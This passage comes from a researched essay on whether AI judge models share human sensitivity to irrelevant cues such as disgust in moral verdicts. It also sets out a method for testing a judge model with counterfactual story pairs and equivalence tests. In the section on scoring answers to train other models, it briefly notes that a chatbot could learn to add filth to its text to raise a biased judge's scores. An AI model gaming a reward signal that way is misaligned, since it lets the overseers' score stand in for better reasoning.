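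A frightened person who understood the options would have no reason to choose A, because even the worst result of B saves two more people. The model seems to have applied the rule that fear makes people avoid uncertainty to a case where that rule makes no sense. This is only one example, but Qwen3-4B's gambling choices fit the same explanation. Even a prompt describing mild fear stopped it gambling entirely. With activation steering, it gambled less than usual but still responded to how much it could win.

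Tak and colleagues suggest that emotional prompting leads a model to use a folk theory, a set of everyday beliefs about how emotions ought to affect choices. They liken activation steering to simulation, in which the emotion changes the process that produces the answer. Under strong steering towards fear, Qwen3-8B wrote "I'm shaking" while trying to choose between two sums of money, then lost track of the question.

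The folk-theory explanation fits the disgust result well. Many people would expect a disgusted person to judge more harshly, and a model told to be disgusted can act on that expectation. Real disgust seems to have very little effect on moral judgment, given Landy and Goodwin's near-zero estimate. In theory, it should have even less effect when its source is obvious, but models explicitly told to feel disgusted still judged more harshly.

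The simulation explanation fits the disgust results less well. If steering reproduced the mental state of someone who had just smelled something foul, condemnation should hardly change. It more likely increased because v came from written expressions of disgust, and people who write that they are disgusted are often condemning somebody. Steering along v could therefore add disapproval as well as nausea. Some of the human experiments probably had the same problem.

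Steering also keeps the emotion active throughout the reasoning and the answer, because the researchers added v at every new word. Ordinary text may not do this. Sofroniew and colleagues found no sign of a lasting mood in Claude Sonnet 4.5, so a brief mention of a bad smell might affect a verdict much less than constant steering does.

Directions of this kind can be found in more than one way. *AI shares emotion with humans across languages and cultures* (2025) describes building them from features inside Google's Gemma-2-9B. A separate network, called a sparse autoencoder, breaks the model's activations into many simpler components, and the researchers combine the ones most prominent in text about a given emotion. They aimed to make the model's language express that emotion. Testing for a change in tone doesn't test whether the model's moral verdicts change.

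Tak and colleagues score a shift as human-aligned if it goes in the direction that human studies have reported. They acknowledge the debate over disgust and warn that a very large shift in the right direction can be unlike human behaviour. Even so, they would score a model that ignored disgust as less human than one that became harsher, although people in the large bitter-drink replication came closer to ignoring it.

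### Do models reproduce findings that fail in people?

A model could have learned about disgust from descriptions of the original experiments. The training text for recent models probably includes many accounts of the hypnosis and bitter-drink studies, and some accounts of the replications. Dentella, Marelli and Rinaldi (2026) point out in *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers* that language models tend to reproduce the patterns most common in their training data. If that data includes a striking result more often than the later failure to replicate it, a model might behave as though the result were true.

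Tak and colleagues raise a similar possibility for the Ultimatum Game, noting that descriptions of this well-known experiment are probably common in training data. In the game, one player offers to split some money and the other can reject the offer, leaving both with nothing. Most of the models the researchers tested rejected unfair offers more often when sadness or disgust was induced, as people reportedly do.

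Models reproduce most published results. *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (2026) summarises work by Cui and colleagues in which GPT-4 reproduced 73 to 81 per cent of main effects (the overall difference that one factor makes) but only 46 to 63 per cent of interactions (where one factor changes the effect of another). The models' effects were often larger than the human ones, and some were significant where the original study had found no effect.

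*Using Large Language Models to Create AI Personas for Replication* (2024) reports a similar success rate for media research, with 84 of 111 main effects (76 per cent) reproduced. The rate for interactions was 27 per cent.

High rates like these could mean that models are reproducing false effects as well as real ones. If only 60 of 100 published effects were real, a model that reproduced 76 of the 100 would have to be reproducing at least 16 false ones. To find out whether models do this, researchers need to start with effects that other laboratories have already retested in people.

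*Identifying Non-Replicable Social Science Studies with Language Models* (2025) tested language models on 14 experiments from Many Labs 2, a large project that repeated psychology studies with human participants. The models mostly did not show the effects that had failed to replicate in people, and they showed some of the effects that had replicated. Small open models matched the human results about as well as GPT-4o did. This is evidence against the idea that models simply repeat what psychologists have published.

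However, 14 experiments is a small sample. The same paper also notes that earlier studies found little variety in models' answers, with most falling into one category. If a model gives the same answer in both conditions, the experiment can't detect an effect, even if one exists.

The models tested by Tak and colleagues also did not follow the published findings on every task. In human studies, angry people gave less to welfare recipients, but anger often made the models recommend more help. The researchers suspect that their version of anger included outrage on the recipients' behalf. Human studies also reported that anger made people rely more on stereotypes, but it did not have this effect on the models.

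Disgust may be a special case because the failed finding matches common sense. People already talk as if disgust and condemnation belong together, so a model could learn the connection without training on psychology papers. The checkerboard effect is far less intuitive. A model relying on folk theory should respond to an instruction to feel disgusted but not to a description of a checkered background, whereas a model repeating published findings might respond to both. This comparison would be easy to run.

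### Moral biases that come from chatbot training

Researchers have better human data on some other biases. In *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) compared models with 285, 474 and 491 people in three experiments. The first covered 22 problems, including whether to allow assisted suicide and whether to save water during a drought.

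The models had a stronger omission bias than people, meaning a preference for doing nothing over acting. Most of them also tended to answer "no" however the question was worded. A model with this bias might say no when asked whether to report an employer's wrongdoing, and no again when asked whether to keep quiet about it. The wording is an incidental cue because it doesn't change the choice. People didn't have this bias toward "no" in the second experiment or in the third, which used everyday dilemmas from Reddit.

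The format of a question can affect models' answers in other ways too. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that replacing the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" with "(A)" and "(B)" changed models' answers to moral questions. They concluded that some earlier claims about models' moral views are not supported. Cheung and colleagues guarded against part of this problem by asking for the same decision in logically equivalent ways.

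*New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) describes a fourth experiment, which looked for the source of the biases. The researchers compared a pretrained Llama 3.1 model with the chatbot version and with Centaur, a version trained on data from psychology experiments. Only the chatbot version had strong omission and yes–no biases. Maier blamed training based on what the company and its users considered good chatbot behaviour.

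Centaur's result doesn't mean that it judges like a person in general. Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, found that its answers diverged from people's when small changes in wording greatly altered a question's meaning.

The comparison of Llama versions is still the best evidence here that training after pretraining can create a moral bias that people lack. It can't show that human ratings were responsible, because chatbot training usually includes example answers as well as preferences. If ratings did play a part, the raters might have preferred cautious advice rather than the word "no" itself, and the model might have learned to say no as a general habit. Reward models may have learned to score jargon more highly in much the same way.

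Other studies trace biases to pretraining. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) swapped the instruction data used to tune models with different pretraining, and the models kept most of their original pattern of cognitive biases. *Relative Value Encoding in Large Language Models* examined a tendency to prefer options that had given good rewards compared with their alternatives, even when another option gave a larger reward in absolute terms. It offers preliminary evidence that this bias can appear without human feedback.

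These results are compatible with those of Cheung and colleagues. Swapping two sets of instruction data shows whether the differences between them matter. If both sets teach a model to be cautious, tuning on either could bias it towards "no", and swapping them would change little.

Preference training can also reduce a bias. *Generative language models exhibit social identity biases* compared several pretrained models with preference-tuned versions and found that the tuned versions tended to show less favouritism towards their own group and less hostility towards others. There is no general rule about whether biases come from the training text or the preference ratings, so researchers have to test each bias separately.

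### Where the disgust effect probably comes from

If a language model judges more harshly when a prompt mentions disgust, it more likely learned this from text than from human raters. Written language contains many examples of disgust and condemnation appearing together. A rater's nausea would barely change the labels, and it wouldn't teach the model to respond to mentions of disgust, because the preference data doesn't record which raters felt sick.

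Ratings could still strengthen the effect without any rater feeling disgusted. Developers train chatbots to follow instructions, and a model told to pretend to be disgusted follows that instruction by giving a harsher verdict. Instruction tuning also widened the gap between unpleasant and neutral stories in all three model families that Shaw and colleagues tested. Activation steering doesn't involve telling the model to act disgusted, so its effect on condemnation is somewhat better evidence that the model learned to associate disgust with condemnation from text.

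Neither Saim and Jiang nor Tak and colleagues compared pretrained models with their tuned versions, which would be the most direct way to find the source of the effect. Researchers could steer both versions towards disgust and ask them to judge the same acts. If the pretrained version became just as harsh, better working conditions for raters would not remove the effect, and developers would have to change the training text or correct the model afterwards.

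## Whether an AI judge should share these sensitivities

Suppose a language model rates an act as more wrong because the prompt mentions a foul smell. Whether that is a fault depends on what the model is for. A campaign group that wants to know how the public will react to a news story needs a model that predicts people's verdicts, including their mistakes. A developer who uses a judge model to train a chatbot needs it to give better answers higher scores. An agency that uses one to decide complaints needs it to treat similar complaints alike. Copying human sensitivities makes most sense for predicting public reactions and is hardest to defend for deciding complaints.

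### Predicting what people will say

Delphi is an AI system that responds to descriptions of everyday acts with short verdicts such as "it's rude". In *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*, Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2025) trained it on Norm Bank, the crowd judgments that Shaw and colleagues later used. Delphi matched the crowd's label on 92.8 per cent of examples held back from training, compared with 79.5 per cent for GPT-4.

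A score like this treats the crowd's judgment as the right answer, so a model that copies the crowd's errors scores higher than one that avoids them. The practice is common. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 papers on the ethical competence of language models and concluded that existing tests focus mainly on whether models match human judgments.

A simulation of people should be tested on whether it reproduces these sensitivities. If gruesome photographs make jurors harsher, a lawyer rehearsing a case in front of a simulated jury wants it to become harsher too. Tak and colleagues think human-like emotional biases may be desirable in a simulation, but treat a model's susceptibility to them as a safety concern when it has to make consistent decisions.

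However, a faithful simulation should copy only the sensitivities that people have. The large replications found almost no effect of cleanliness words, checkerboards or incidental disgust, so a model that predicts people well should hardly react to them. A model that ignores a cue is wrong by the amount the cue shifts people's judgements. A model that shifts in the same direction but more than twice as far is wrong by more than that, so ignoring the cue gives the better prediction.

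Landy and Goodwin's estimate for disgust, d = 0.11, would shift an even split between "wrong" and "not wrong" by about four points, to 54–46. In the Norm Bank test, GPT-4.1's probability of "wrong" was 25 points higher after unpleasant stories than after neutral ones. If people would have shifted by four points, GPT-4.1 was off by 21, and a model unaffected by the stories would have been off by four. The comparison is rough because the human estimate comes from smells, drinks and films as well as written material. But the gap is so large that GPT-4.1 should react less, whether the goal is to simulate people accurately or to judge impartially.

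A simulation of people and an AI judge should differ only on sensitivities that people have been reliably shown to have. Screen layout changed how often people labelled tweets as hate speech, and people ranked pictures of attractive faces higher even when they were asked about image quality. A simulation of those people should reproduce both effects, but an AI judge of hate speech or image quality should not.

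### Who decides which influences are irrelevant?

To remove an influence from an AI judge, a developer has to decide that the influence is irrelevant, and it's fair to ask what gives a technology company the authority to make that decision. Someone who believes that purity is part of morality might suspect that a company correcting for "disgust bias" was replacing their values with its own.

Jiang and colleagues had a similar worry when they designed Delphi. Giving it a few general principles would have required them to choose those principles. They argued that learning from many people's verdicts on familiar situations reduces the role of the researchers' own values, but admitted that it doesn't eliminate that role.

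Talat, Blix and colleagues (2021), in *A Word on Machine Ethics*, replied that Delphi was not as neutral as this suggests. Answering a new question with "it's wrong" amounts to telling someone what to do, which goes further than reporting that most people condemn an act. They also objected to treating the average verdict as the correct one. The average of many guesses at an ox's weight can come very close to the truth because the ox has a weight that anyone can check. Moral questions have no such check, and majorities have been badly wrong about them. They gave the example of hostility towards Roma people, which is common in parts of Europe and could be learned by a model trained on crowd ratings.

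Incidental cues can bias a crowd's average guess even on a factual question, such as the weight of an ox. If everyone sees the ox through a window that makes it look bigger, the average guess will be too high. So even someone who trusts the crowd on moral questions has a reason to ask under what conditions people made their judgments.

Leaving the ratings alone is also a choice, so it doesn't avoid the question of authority either. The developer chose the raters, the instructions and the screen layout, and different choices would have produced different labels. Norm Bank's judgments came mainly from educated, white crowdworkers in the United States. There may be no neutral way to present a dilemma. Talat and colleagues cite an experiment in which people chose differently in virtual reality than when they read the same dilemma as text.

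The raters themselves are a better authority on which cues should count. Most people would say that a smell in the room should make no difference to how wrong a theft is. A rater who learned that the smell had added a point to their score would probably want to remove it, but would stand by a point added because the victim was poor. Asking raters which influences they endorse doesn't require the developer to have a moral theory, and it lets a person who cares about purity say that a defiled grave matters but the rater's dirty desk does not.

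The test is better for rejecting influences than for accepting them. A prejudiced rater may stand by the prejudice, so raters' endorsement alone doesn't make an influence acceptable. The question also has to be about the cue in general rather than a particular verdict, because Wu found that people will defend even an answer they rejected.

### Considered judgments

Philosophers have long distinguished careful moral judgments from whatever a person happens to say. In *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics*, John Rawls (1951) proposed looking for moral principles by studying the "considered judgments" of competent judges (reasonable people, not court officials). A competent judge is reasonably intelligent and well informed, can imagine having other people's interests, and tries to allow for their own emotional and moral leanings.

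Rawls then limited which of these people's judgments count. Among other things:

- the judge has nothing to gain or fear from the decision;
- the case is a real conflict of interests and not a hypothetical one;
- the judge has looked carefully into the facts and heard from everyone concerned;
- the judge feels certain of the verdict;
- competent judges at other times and places have decided similar cases in the same way.

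A rating that goes from 5 to 6 when somebody opens a bottle of fish essence fails the last condition, because it would have been different in a room without the smell. But Rawls wrote that the actual causes of a considered judgment were irrelevant to his method, even if they were emotional attitudes. A verdict that comes from disgust can therefore count if competent people reach it reliably.

An AI judge can be consistent without being stable in Rawls's sense. Two reward models, one trained on labels from a smelly office and the other on labels from a clean office, could each be perfectly consistent and still disagree, even though no fact about the case explains the difference. Running the same model twice can't reveal this disagreement, because each model would repeat its own verdict.

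Jiang and colleagues present Delphi as a large-scale version of Rawls's 1951 proposal, which they describe as showing many moral scenarios to various people and looking for patterns. This description leaves out most of Rawls's conditions. Crowdworkers judged short phrases about hypothetical acts, with no inquiry into the facts and nobody to argue the other side, and collecting more judgments of this kind doesn't make them considered ones. Some of the verdicts were not moral judgments. Talat and colleagues note that Delphi said "It's bad" about drinking soy milk with a soy allergy, which is medical advice.

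Jiang and colleagues recognise that crowds share prejudices. They point out that Rawls later added principles of justice that could overrule common opinion. In this method, known as reflective equilibrium, principles and judgments correct each other. They suggest combining crowd data with similar constraints. A rule that smells and backgrounds must not change a verdict would be easy to add, since it's hard to think of a moral outlook that would object.

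The same conditions limit what the psychology experiments can show. The Heinz, trolley and kitten cases are hypothetical, and most participants had no reason to think hard about them. Even if disgust had greatly affected their ratings, that would not have shown that it affects the judgments Rawls cared about.

Roderick Firth's 1952 ideal observer theory sets a higher standard, roughly that an act is right if an ideal observer would approve of it. According to EPFL's summary, this observer knows every non-moral fact, can perceive and imagine everything vividly, has no personal interest, is dispassionate and consistent, and is otherwise normal. Such an observer would know that their nausea came from a bottle on the table and had nothing to do with the act.

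One objection is that a dispassionate observer might be too cold to understand suffering. Firth answers that the observer can also vividly imagine everyone's experience, and so won't overlook a victim's pain. An AI judge is neither fully dispassionate nor fully able to imagine others' experience, so making it less emotional could leave it indifferent as well as impartial. The remedy is to remove particular irrelevant influences while preserving its response to suffering.

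### Can disgust carry moral information?

The best-known defence of disgust is *The Wisdom of Repugnance* (1997), an essay against human cloning by the bioethicist Leon Kass. Kass granted that revulsion is not an argument, and that people now calmly accept some things that once disgusted them. But he thought that in important cases repugnance expresses wisdom that people can't fully put into words. Someone who could explain exactly what is wrong with incest or cannibalism but felt nothing would seem to be missing something. If Kass is right, an AI judge with no counterpart to disgust might approve of acts that people rightly reject but can't argue against.

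Martha Nussbaum replied to this line of thought in *Hiding from Humanity* (2004), arguing that disgust is about contamination more than harm, and that dominant groups have repeatedly directed it at people they wanted to keep down, including Jews, women and gay men. She contrasted it with anger at a wrong, where the angry person can point to an injury and others can check whether it happened. In *Yuck!* (2011), the philosopher Daniel Kelly argued that disgust evolved to help people avoid poison and infection. It goes off too easily because missing a real danger can be fatal, while a false alarm only means going without a meal. Human groups later used the same response to enforce social rules, and it still overreacts. Kelly concluded that disgust does not support moral claims.

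Kass's critics have the stronger argument about law, but the dispute hardly matters for incidental cues. Kass was defending disgust at the act itself, and nothing in the essay suggests that disgust at a smell in the room is a guide to the ethics of cloning. Someone who thinks disgust is a moral signal has an extra reason to exclude disgust that comes from an unrelated source.

The two kinds of disgust may be hard to separate inside a model. Tak and colleagues increased condemnation by adding a single disgust direction to a model's activations. Subtracting that direction might weaken the model's response to both a foul smell and a desecrated corpse. Kass would object to weakening the response to the corpse, and many raters might too.

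### Do these effects discredit human judgment?

If irrelevant details change people's moral verdicts, perhaps human ratings are a poor standard for AI judges. The philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong made the underlying argument in *Framing Moral Intuitions* (2008): wording and order change many moral intuitions but can't change what is right, so some of those intuitions must be mistaken. He concluded that people who can't tell which ones are mistaken shouldn't trust any of them without independent support.

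In a famous example, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman (1981) asked people to choose between two responses to a disease expected to kill 600. When the safe option was described as saving 200 people, 72 per cent chose it, but only 22 per cent did when the same option was described as resulting in 400 deaths.

Joshua May replied in *Regard for Reason in the Moral Mind* (2018) that most such effects are too small to show that moral beliefs are generally unreliable. Someone who moves from "very wrong" to "fairly wrong" still thinks the act is wrong. In *How to Debunk Moral Beliefs* (2019), Victor Kumar and May argue that to discredit a large set of moral beliefs, a critic has to find an influence that is both a main basis for those beliefs and a bad one. Incidental disgust is a bad basis but has too little influence to qualify, and harm and intention, which have a great deal of influence, are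 good bases. Kumar and May think debunking can still work against small, specific groups of beliefs.

Framing is the hardest case for them because it is irrelevant but does affect moral judgments. McDonald and colleagues, including Sinnott-Armstrong, pooled 146 experiments in *Valence framing effects on moral judgments* (2021) and found an average effect of d = 0.50, or 0.22 after correcting for publication bias. On an evenly divided question, a d of 0.22 would change about nine verdicts in a hundred, which is enough to make close calls doubtful but leaves most verdicts unchanged.

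This reply is a stronger defence of human judgment than of AI judges. Unpleasant stories changed the models' Norm Bank verdicts far more than incidental cues change people's, so the influence on those verdicts was both irrelevant and large. Human verdicts can be a reasonable standard on the whole even if a model trained on them is unreliable in ways that people are not.

### Context that people think matters

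An AI judge should consider more than the act itself. Delphi classifies killing a bear as wrong but killing a bear to save a child as okay, and most people would want it to make that distinction.

Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, tested 22 models on details of this kind. They wrote up to three variations of each of 302 dilemmas in which one option breaks a moral rule, such as killing a gang leader to free hostages. One variation spelled out the benefit of breaking the rule, one described the victims' suffering vividly, and one replaced strangers with people close to the decision-maker, such as "your family". These changes made nearly all the models more willing to break the rule, mostly by 5 to 15 percentage points.

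A survey of 132 people on 20 of the dilemmas found shifts of similar size. People reacted most strongly to close relationships (12.2 points), then to vivid suffering (10.5) and stated benefits (8.3), while most models reacted most strongly to stated benefits.

These details are harder to classify than a smell. Many people would stand by the difference because they think a parent has special duties to a child, although a strict utilitarian would call it favouritism. Vivid suffering is even harder to classify, because "terrified screams" may add information about how bad the situation is or may only make a known fact more gripping. The worry about developers' authority is serious here because reasonable people disagree about what should count.

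Models that agreed with people's verdicts did not always react to context as people do. Conversely, OpenHermes, a small open model, agreed with the survey on only 7 of the 20 original dilemmas, but its shifts after vivid descriptions correlated with people's at 0.61. However, with 20 dilemmas, a correlation has to reach about 0.45 to be statistically significant, and only 3 of the 18 correlations that Sauter and Schirmer report for the best-matching models do. Sauter and Schirmer also did not test the effect of adding irrelevant text, so some of the models' shifts may come from the extra text rather than its content.

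Sauter and Schirmer describe three policies for a model faced with moral dilemmas: decline to answer, apply rules rigidly, or weigh context roughly as people do. They suggest that a legal system might need less sensitivity and a personal assistant more. They could raise or lower the sensitivity of Llama-3.1-8B by steering its activations, which lowered its scores on general benchmarks by 1 to 3 points. The strongest setting reversed the effect, so a detail that should have counted in favour of an act counted against it.

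### Scoring answers to train other models

There is some reason for a reward model to share its raters' tastes. If users find lists easier to read, a chatbot that learns to write lists serves them well. The argument is weaker for moral verdicts, because the chatbot's answer can affect people other than the user and because the raters themselves would not endorse being influenced by cues such as colour or cleanliness.

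Training also gives a cue more influence than it had over any rater, because a language model can control the cues in its own text, unlike the smell of a rater's office. If a judge model scores condemnation more highly when the scene is filthy, the language model could learn to add filth to its descriptions instead of improving its reasons.

Copying a quirk into one model also removes the protection that groups of people get from averaging their judgments. If nine raters have unrelated quirks of similar size, their average is off by about a third as much as a typical rater. Nine copies of one model share the same quirk, so averaging their judgments doesn't reduce the error it causes.

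Developers' published policies allow models to use moral intuitions but don't endorse everything that influences those intuitions. In its January 2026 constitution for its Claude models, Anthropic asks Claude to adjust moral principles and intuitions in light of each other, much like reflective equilibrium. Under that approach, an intuition that depends on a smell is an obvious one to revise. In the 2025 version of its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, OpenAI said that the factual parts of an answer should not depend on how the user phrases the question. That rule addresses one kind of cue sensitivity, but it was written for facts, not moral verdicts. OpenAI reorganised the document in October 2026 and made faithfulness to human intent its foundation. A model that follows intent should treat "What would most people say?" and "Was this wrong?" as different questions.

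### Deciding cases

When a judge's verdict decides what happens to someone, the main objection to sensitivity to incidental cues is that it is unfair. Two people who did the same thing should not get different outcomes because one complaint happened to mention a dirty kitchen.

An experiment with US federal judges complicates this. Spamann and Klöhn (2016), in *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*, gave the judges 55 minutes to decide an appeal in a war crimes case. They varied whether the defendant was sympathetic and whether a weak precedent supported the lower court's decision. The rate at which judges upheld that decision differed by 45 per cent between the two defendants, while the precedent had no detectable effect. The judges' written reasons discussed the precedent but never mentioned the defendant's characteristics.

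In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave the same case to GPT-4o. The model followed the precedent and ignored the sympathetic portrayal, as law students had in an earlier version of the experiment.

The human result is imprecise because Spamann and Klöhn tested only 32 judges. If half saw each defendant and the 45 per cent figure is in percentage points, the 95 per cent interval runs from roughly 10 to 80 points. A study of that size would miss a 30-point effect of precedent more than half the time, so it doesn't show that judges ignore precedent.

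Posner and Saran don't regard GPT-4o's behaviour as a success. *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (2025), a summary that Anthropic's Claude drafted and they edited, argues that experienced judges are presumably better than students, so their departures from strict rules are probably part of good judging. Justice William Brennan similarly called sensitivity to one's "intuitive and passionate responses" a desirable part of the judicial process, according to the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy.

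The argument doesn't justify the step from what experienced judges do to what they should do, since experience can teach bad habits as well as wisdom. *Heart Versus Head* (2015) notes that judicial oaths require judges to put aside their feelings about the people before them. None of the judges gave the defendant's character as a reason, which is odd if they thought it was a good one, although they may have known that the law didn't allow it.

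Still, sympathy for a defendant is a different kind of influence from a smell. Spamann and Klöhn call the defendant's characteristics legally irrelevant, but they may still matter morally. In sentencing, the law requires judges to consider a defendant's background. Someone can therefore want an AI judge to respond to remorse or hardship where the law allows it, but ignore the colour of the courtroom floor.

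Ignoring sympathy can be right when deciding a case but wrong when predicting how human judges would decide it. When Posner and Saran asked GPT-4o to predict how a panel of judges would rule, it still ignored sympathy, so it predicted them poorly. The summary attributes this to the model's architecture, but a few unsuccessful prompts can't establish that, and newer models may respond differently. A model that ignores sympathy in a legal brief may also still respond to other cues, as the later GPT-4.1's reaction to unpleasant stories suggests.

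In a 2026 lecture described in the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, Posner gave a separate reason to keep people in charge of close cases: "I want a human to flip the coin so we can argue about it." Talat and colleagues similarly argue that people need to be able to contest a moral judgment and hold someone responsible for it, and that a model trained on thousands of anonymous ratings gives them nobody to argue with. This objection would apply even to an AI judge that was not sensitive to incidental cues.

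## How to test an AI judge for cue sensitivity and reduce it

Suppose a judge model rates how wrong an act is on a scale from 1 to 7, and its developer suspects that unpleasant smells in a story make its ratings harsher. The first step is to measure any effect, whether the developer wants smells to have no influence on the ratings or the same influence they have on people's judgments.

### Choose the cue and the smallest shift that matters

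If a developer decides in advance how small an effect must be to not matter, an experiment can show that a smell's effect on a judge is that small. No experiment can show that the effect is exactly zero. *Making 'null effects' informative* gives an example from medicine. Patients with lower back pain mark their pain on a 100-millimetre line, and the smallest improvement they notice is about 9 millimetres. Researchers can therefore treat smaller differences as unimportant.

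For an AI judge, the limit depends on how the score is used. Training a language model on a reward can amplify a small shift. With λ = 0.1, as in the lost-wallet example, a shift of 0.01 points between two rewards turns an even choice into 52.5 per cent against 47.5, which many developers could accept. A shift of 0.1 points turns it into 73 against 27. For the judge that rates wrongness from 1 to 7, suppose the developer treats an average shift of less than 0.1 points as negligible.

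### Write the versions

The developer then writes several versions of each story. For a story about a shop cashier who takes £20 from the till, they could be:

- Unpleasant cue: the story includes the sentence "A lorry outside smells of rotting fish."
- Neutral cue: the sentence is "A lorry outside has a green door."
- Meaningless edit: the neutral version, with "store" instead of "shop".
- Relevant change: the neutral version, with £2,000 instead of £20.

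The first two versions form the counterfactual pair. Both mention a lorry and are about equally long, so any difference in rating probably comes from the smell. Comparing the smelly version with a story that has no lorry would also measure the effect of adding a sentence, which accounted for most of the effect in some of Shaw and colleagues' tests. The meaningless edit shows how much ratings move when nothing of interest changes. The relevant change shows whether the test can detect a difference that should affect the rating. If the judge rates a theft of £2,000 no more harshly than one of £20, finding no effect of the smell is only weak evidence that the judge ignores such cues.

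The smell comes from a lorry because readers might infer from a smelly shop that the owner neglects it or treats the staff badly, and either could affect how wrong the theft seems. To check for such inferences, the developer can show each version to a different group of people and ask factual questions, such as how well the owner treats the staff. If the groups' answers differ, the smell is not purely incidental in that story.

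Published dilemmas make poor test items, because a model that has read about Heinz or the runaway trolley many times might repeat a familiar verdict regardless of the cue. New stories reduce this risk, and adding a few published ones shows whether the model treats them differently from the new ones.

The stories also have to avoid a ceiling effect. The developer can run the neutral versions first, keep the stories with ratings near the middle, and then collect fresh ratings, since some will have landed in the middle by chance. If the model's probabilities are available, log-odds also help, because a rise from 99 to 99.9 per cent is small in percentage points but large in log-odds (from 4.6 to 6.9).

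### Rewrite twice when a cue runs through the text

A tester can change a smell by editing one sentence, but a cue such as a gloomy tone affects the whole text. Developers often have a language model rewrite the text, but the model may change other things too. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) found in *RATE* that GPT-4o nearly always corrected typos, even when they told it to change only one feature.

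Their solution is double rewriting, which Bharadwaj and colleagues later used to make their pairs. The developer has a model make a cheerful text gloomy, then make the result cheerful again, and the judge scores only the two rewrites. Both have the model's tidy spelling, so the typos no longer affect the comparison.

Reber and colleagues tested the method on whether a film review begins with a vowel, which shouldn't affect its score. They added typos only to the reviews that began with a vowel. A reward model gave one of these reviews −7.6. GPT-4o's rewrite, which began with a consonant and had no typos, scored −5.6, so a single rewrite makes the vowel appear to lower the score by two points. When GPT-4o rewrote that text to begin with a vowel again, the score stayed at −5.6, so comparing the two rewrites gives an estimated effect of zero. Across all the reviews, adding more typos pushed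 the single-rewrite estimate further from zero, while the double-rewrite estimate stayed close to it.

The errors cancel if the rewriting model makes the same kinds of accidental change when it adds the cue as when it removes it, and if those changes affect the score equally with and without the cue. These conditions could fail for moral stories. A model that makes a scene filthy might also make the thief nastier, then make the thief nicer when it cleans the scene up. That error would stay in the estimate because it reverses along with the cue, so somebody still has to read a sample of the rewrites.

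It cost only about $60 to rewrite each of 25,000 film reviews twice. The double-rewrite method can also change the conclusion. When Reber and colleagues instead compared the average scores of long and short answers, several leading reward models seemed much more sensitive to length than they did under the double-rewrite method.

### Rerun the judge

A judge model may rate the same story 5 on one run and 6 on the next. Suppose its ratings of any one text have a standard deviation of 0.5 and the smell has no effect. The difference between its ratings of the smelly and neutral versions then has a standard deviation of 0.5 × √2, or 0.71. If the differences follow a bell curve, their average size, ignoring direction, is about 0.8 times that, or 0.56 points. Noise alone would therefore produce an average absolute shift of more than half a point on a seven-point scale, even though the signed shift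 would average out to about zero.

Running the judge several times on each version and averaging the ratings reduces this:

absolute shift from noise alone ≈ 1.13 × SD / √(runs per version)

The noise produces an absolute shift of 0.28 points with four runs per version and 0.18 with ten. This shift never reaches zero, so the developer should compare the absolute shift for the cue with the absolute shift between two sets of runs on the same version.

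Some researchers set the judge to choose its most probable output every time, which makes repeated runs agree almost exactly. Reward models normally give the same text the same score anyway. But a meaningless edit, such as changing "shop" to "store", could still alter the score, so the absolute shift it causes is a better baseline for these judges than the variation between runs.

### Show that the average shift is negligible

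An ordinary significance test checks whether the average shift differs from zero. *Exact Power and Sample Size Calculations for the Two One-Sided Tests* emphasises that a non-significant result doesn't establish that the shift is negligible. The study may have been too small to detect it.

An equivalence test asks whether the data rule out a shift as large as the developer's limit. *Equivalence Tests* describes the usual method, which runs two one-sided tests. For paired ratings and a limit of 0.1 points, they are:

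t₁ = (average shift + 0.1) / (SD / √n)

t₂ = (average shift − 0.1) / (SD / √n)

n is the number of pairs and SD is the standard deviation of the differences within pairs. In a large sample, the shift counts as negligible if t₁ is above 1.645 and t₂ is below −1.645. Equivalently, the 90 per cent interval for the average shift must lie entirely between −0.1 and 0.1.

Suppose the differences have a standard deviation of 0.8. To have a 90 per cent chance of passing when the true shift is zero, the developer needs about this many pairs:

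n = ((1.645 + 1.645) × 0.8 / 0.1)² ≈ 690

The first 1.645 sets the significance level at 5 per cent, and the second sets the power at 90 per cent. The average could be too high or too low by chance, so the 10 per cent risk of failure is split into 5 per cent on each side. *Lack of context modulation in human single neuron responses* uses the same approximation to compare two separate groups.

The table shows some possible results, all with a standard deviation of 0.8.

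| Pairs | Average shift | 90% interval | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.00 | −0.13 to 0.13 | Too few pairs to tell |
| 690 | 0.03 | −0.02 to 0.08 | Negligible |
| 690 | 0.08 | 0.03 to 0.13 | A real shift, which may exceed the limit |
| 5,000 | 0.04 | 0.02 to 0.06 | A real shift, but negligible |

With 100 pairs, a common number in studies of AI judges, this judge could not pass even if its average shift were zero. The calculation also assumes that the pairs are independent, but ten versions of the same theft provide less information than ten different stories.

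### Look for opposite shifts

A judge can pass the equivalence test and still be sensitive to the smell. It might become harsher about thefts and more lenient about lies, so that the average change is zero.

The spread of the differences can reveal this. In the example, noise alone would give them a standard deviation of 0.71, but the actual figure is 0.8. Variances of independent effects add, so the variance left for the smell is 0.8² − 0.71², or about 0.14, which is a standard deviation of 0.37. If the smell's real effects follow a bell curve centred on zero, it moves about 18 per cent of the stories by more than half a point in either direction. The developer should therefore report the signed shift, the absolute shift and the absolute shift for the meaningless edit.

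Christian and Mazor (2026), in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, found opposite shifts of this kind. They wrote 60 disputes, such as one between roommates over cleaning, and gave GPT-4.1 both sides' accounts. They varied only the order of the accounts and which one was the user's. GPT-4.1 favoured the user on average, but favoured the other person in a minority of disputes. Christian and Mazor point out that a bias against one user doesn't make up for a bias towards another.

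### Compare the judge with people

Next, people should rate the same stories, but nobody should see both versions of a story. Each person can rate some stories with the smell and others without it, so that everyone serves as their own comparison, as in the hypnosis experiments. The human effect is probably very small, so the study will need many people and stories.

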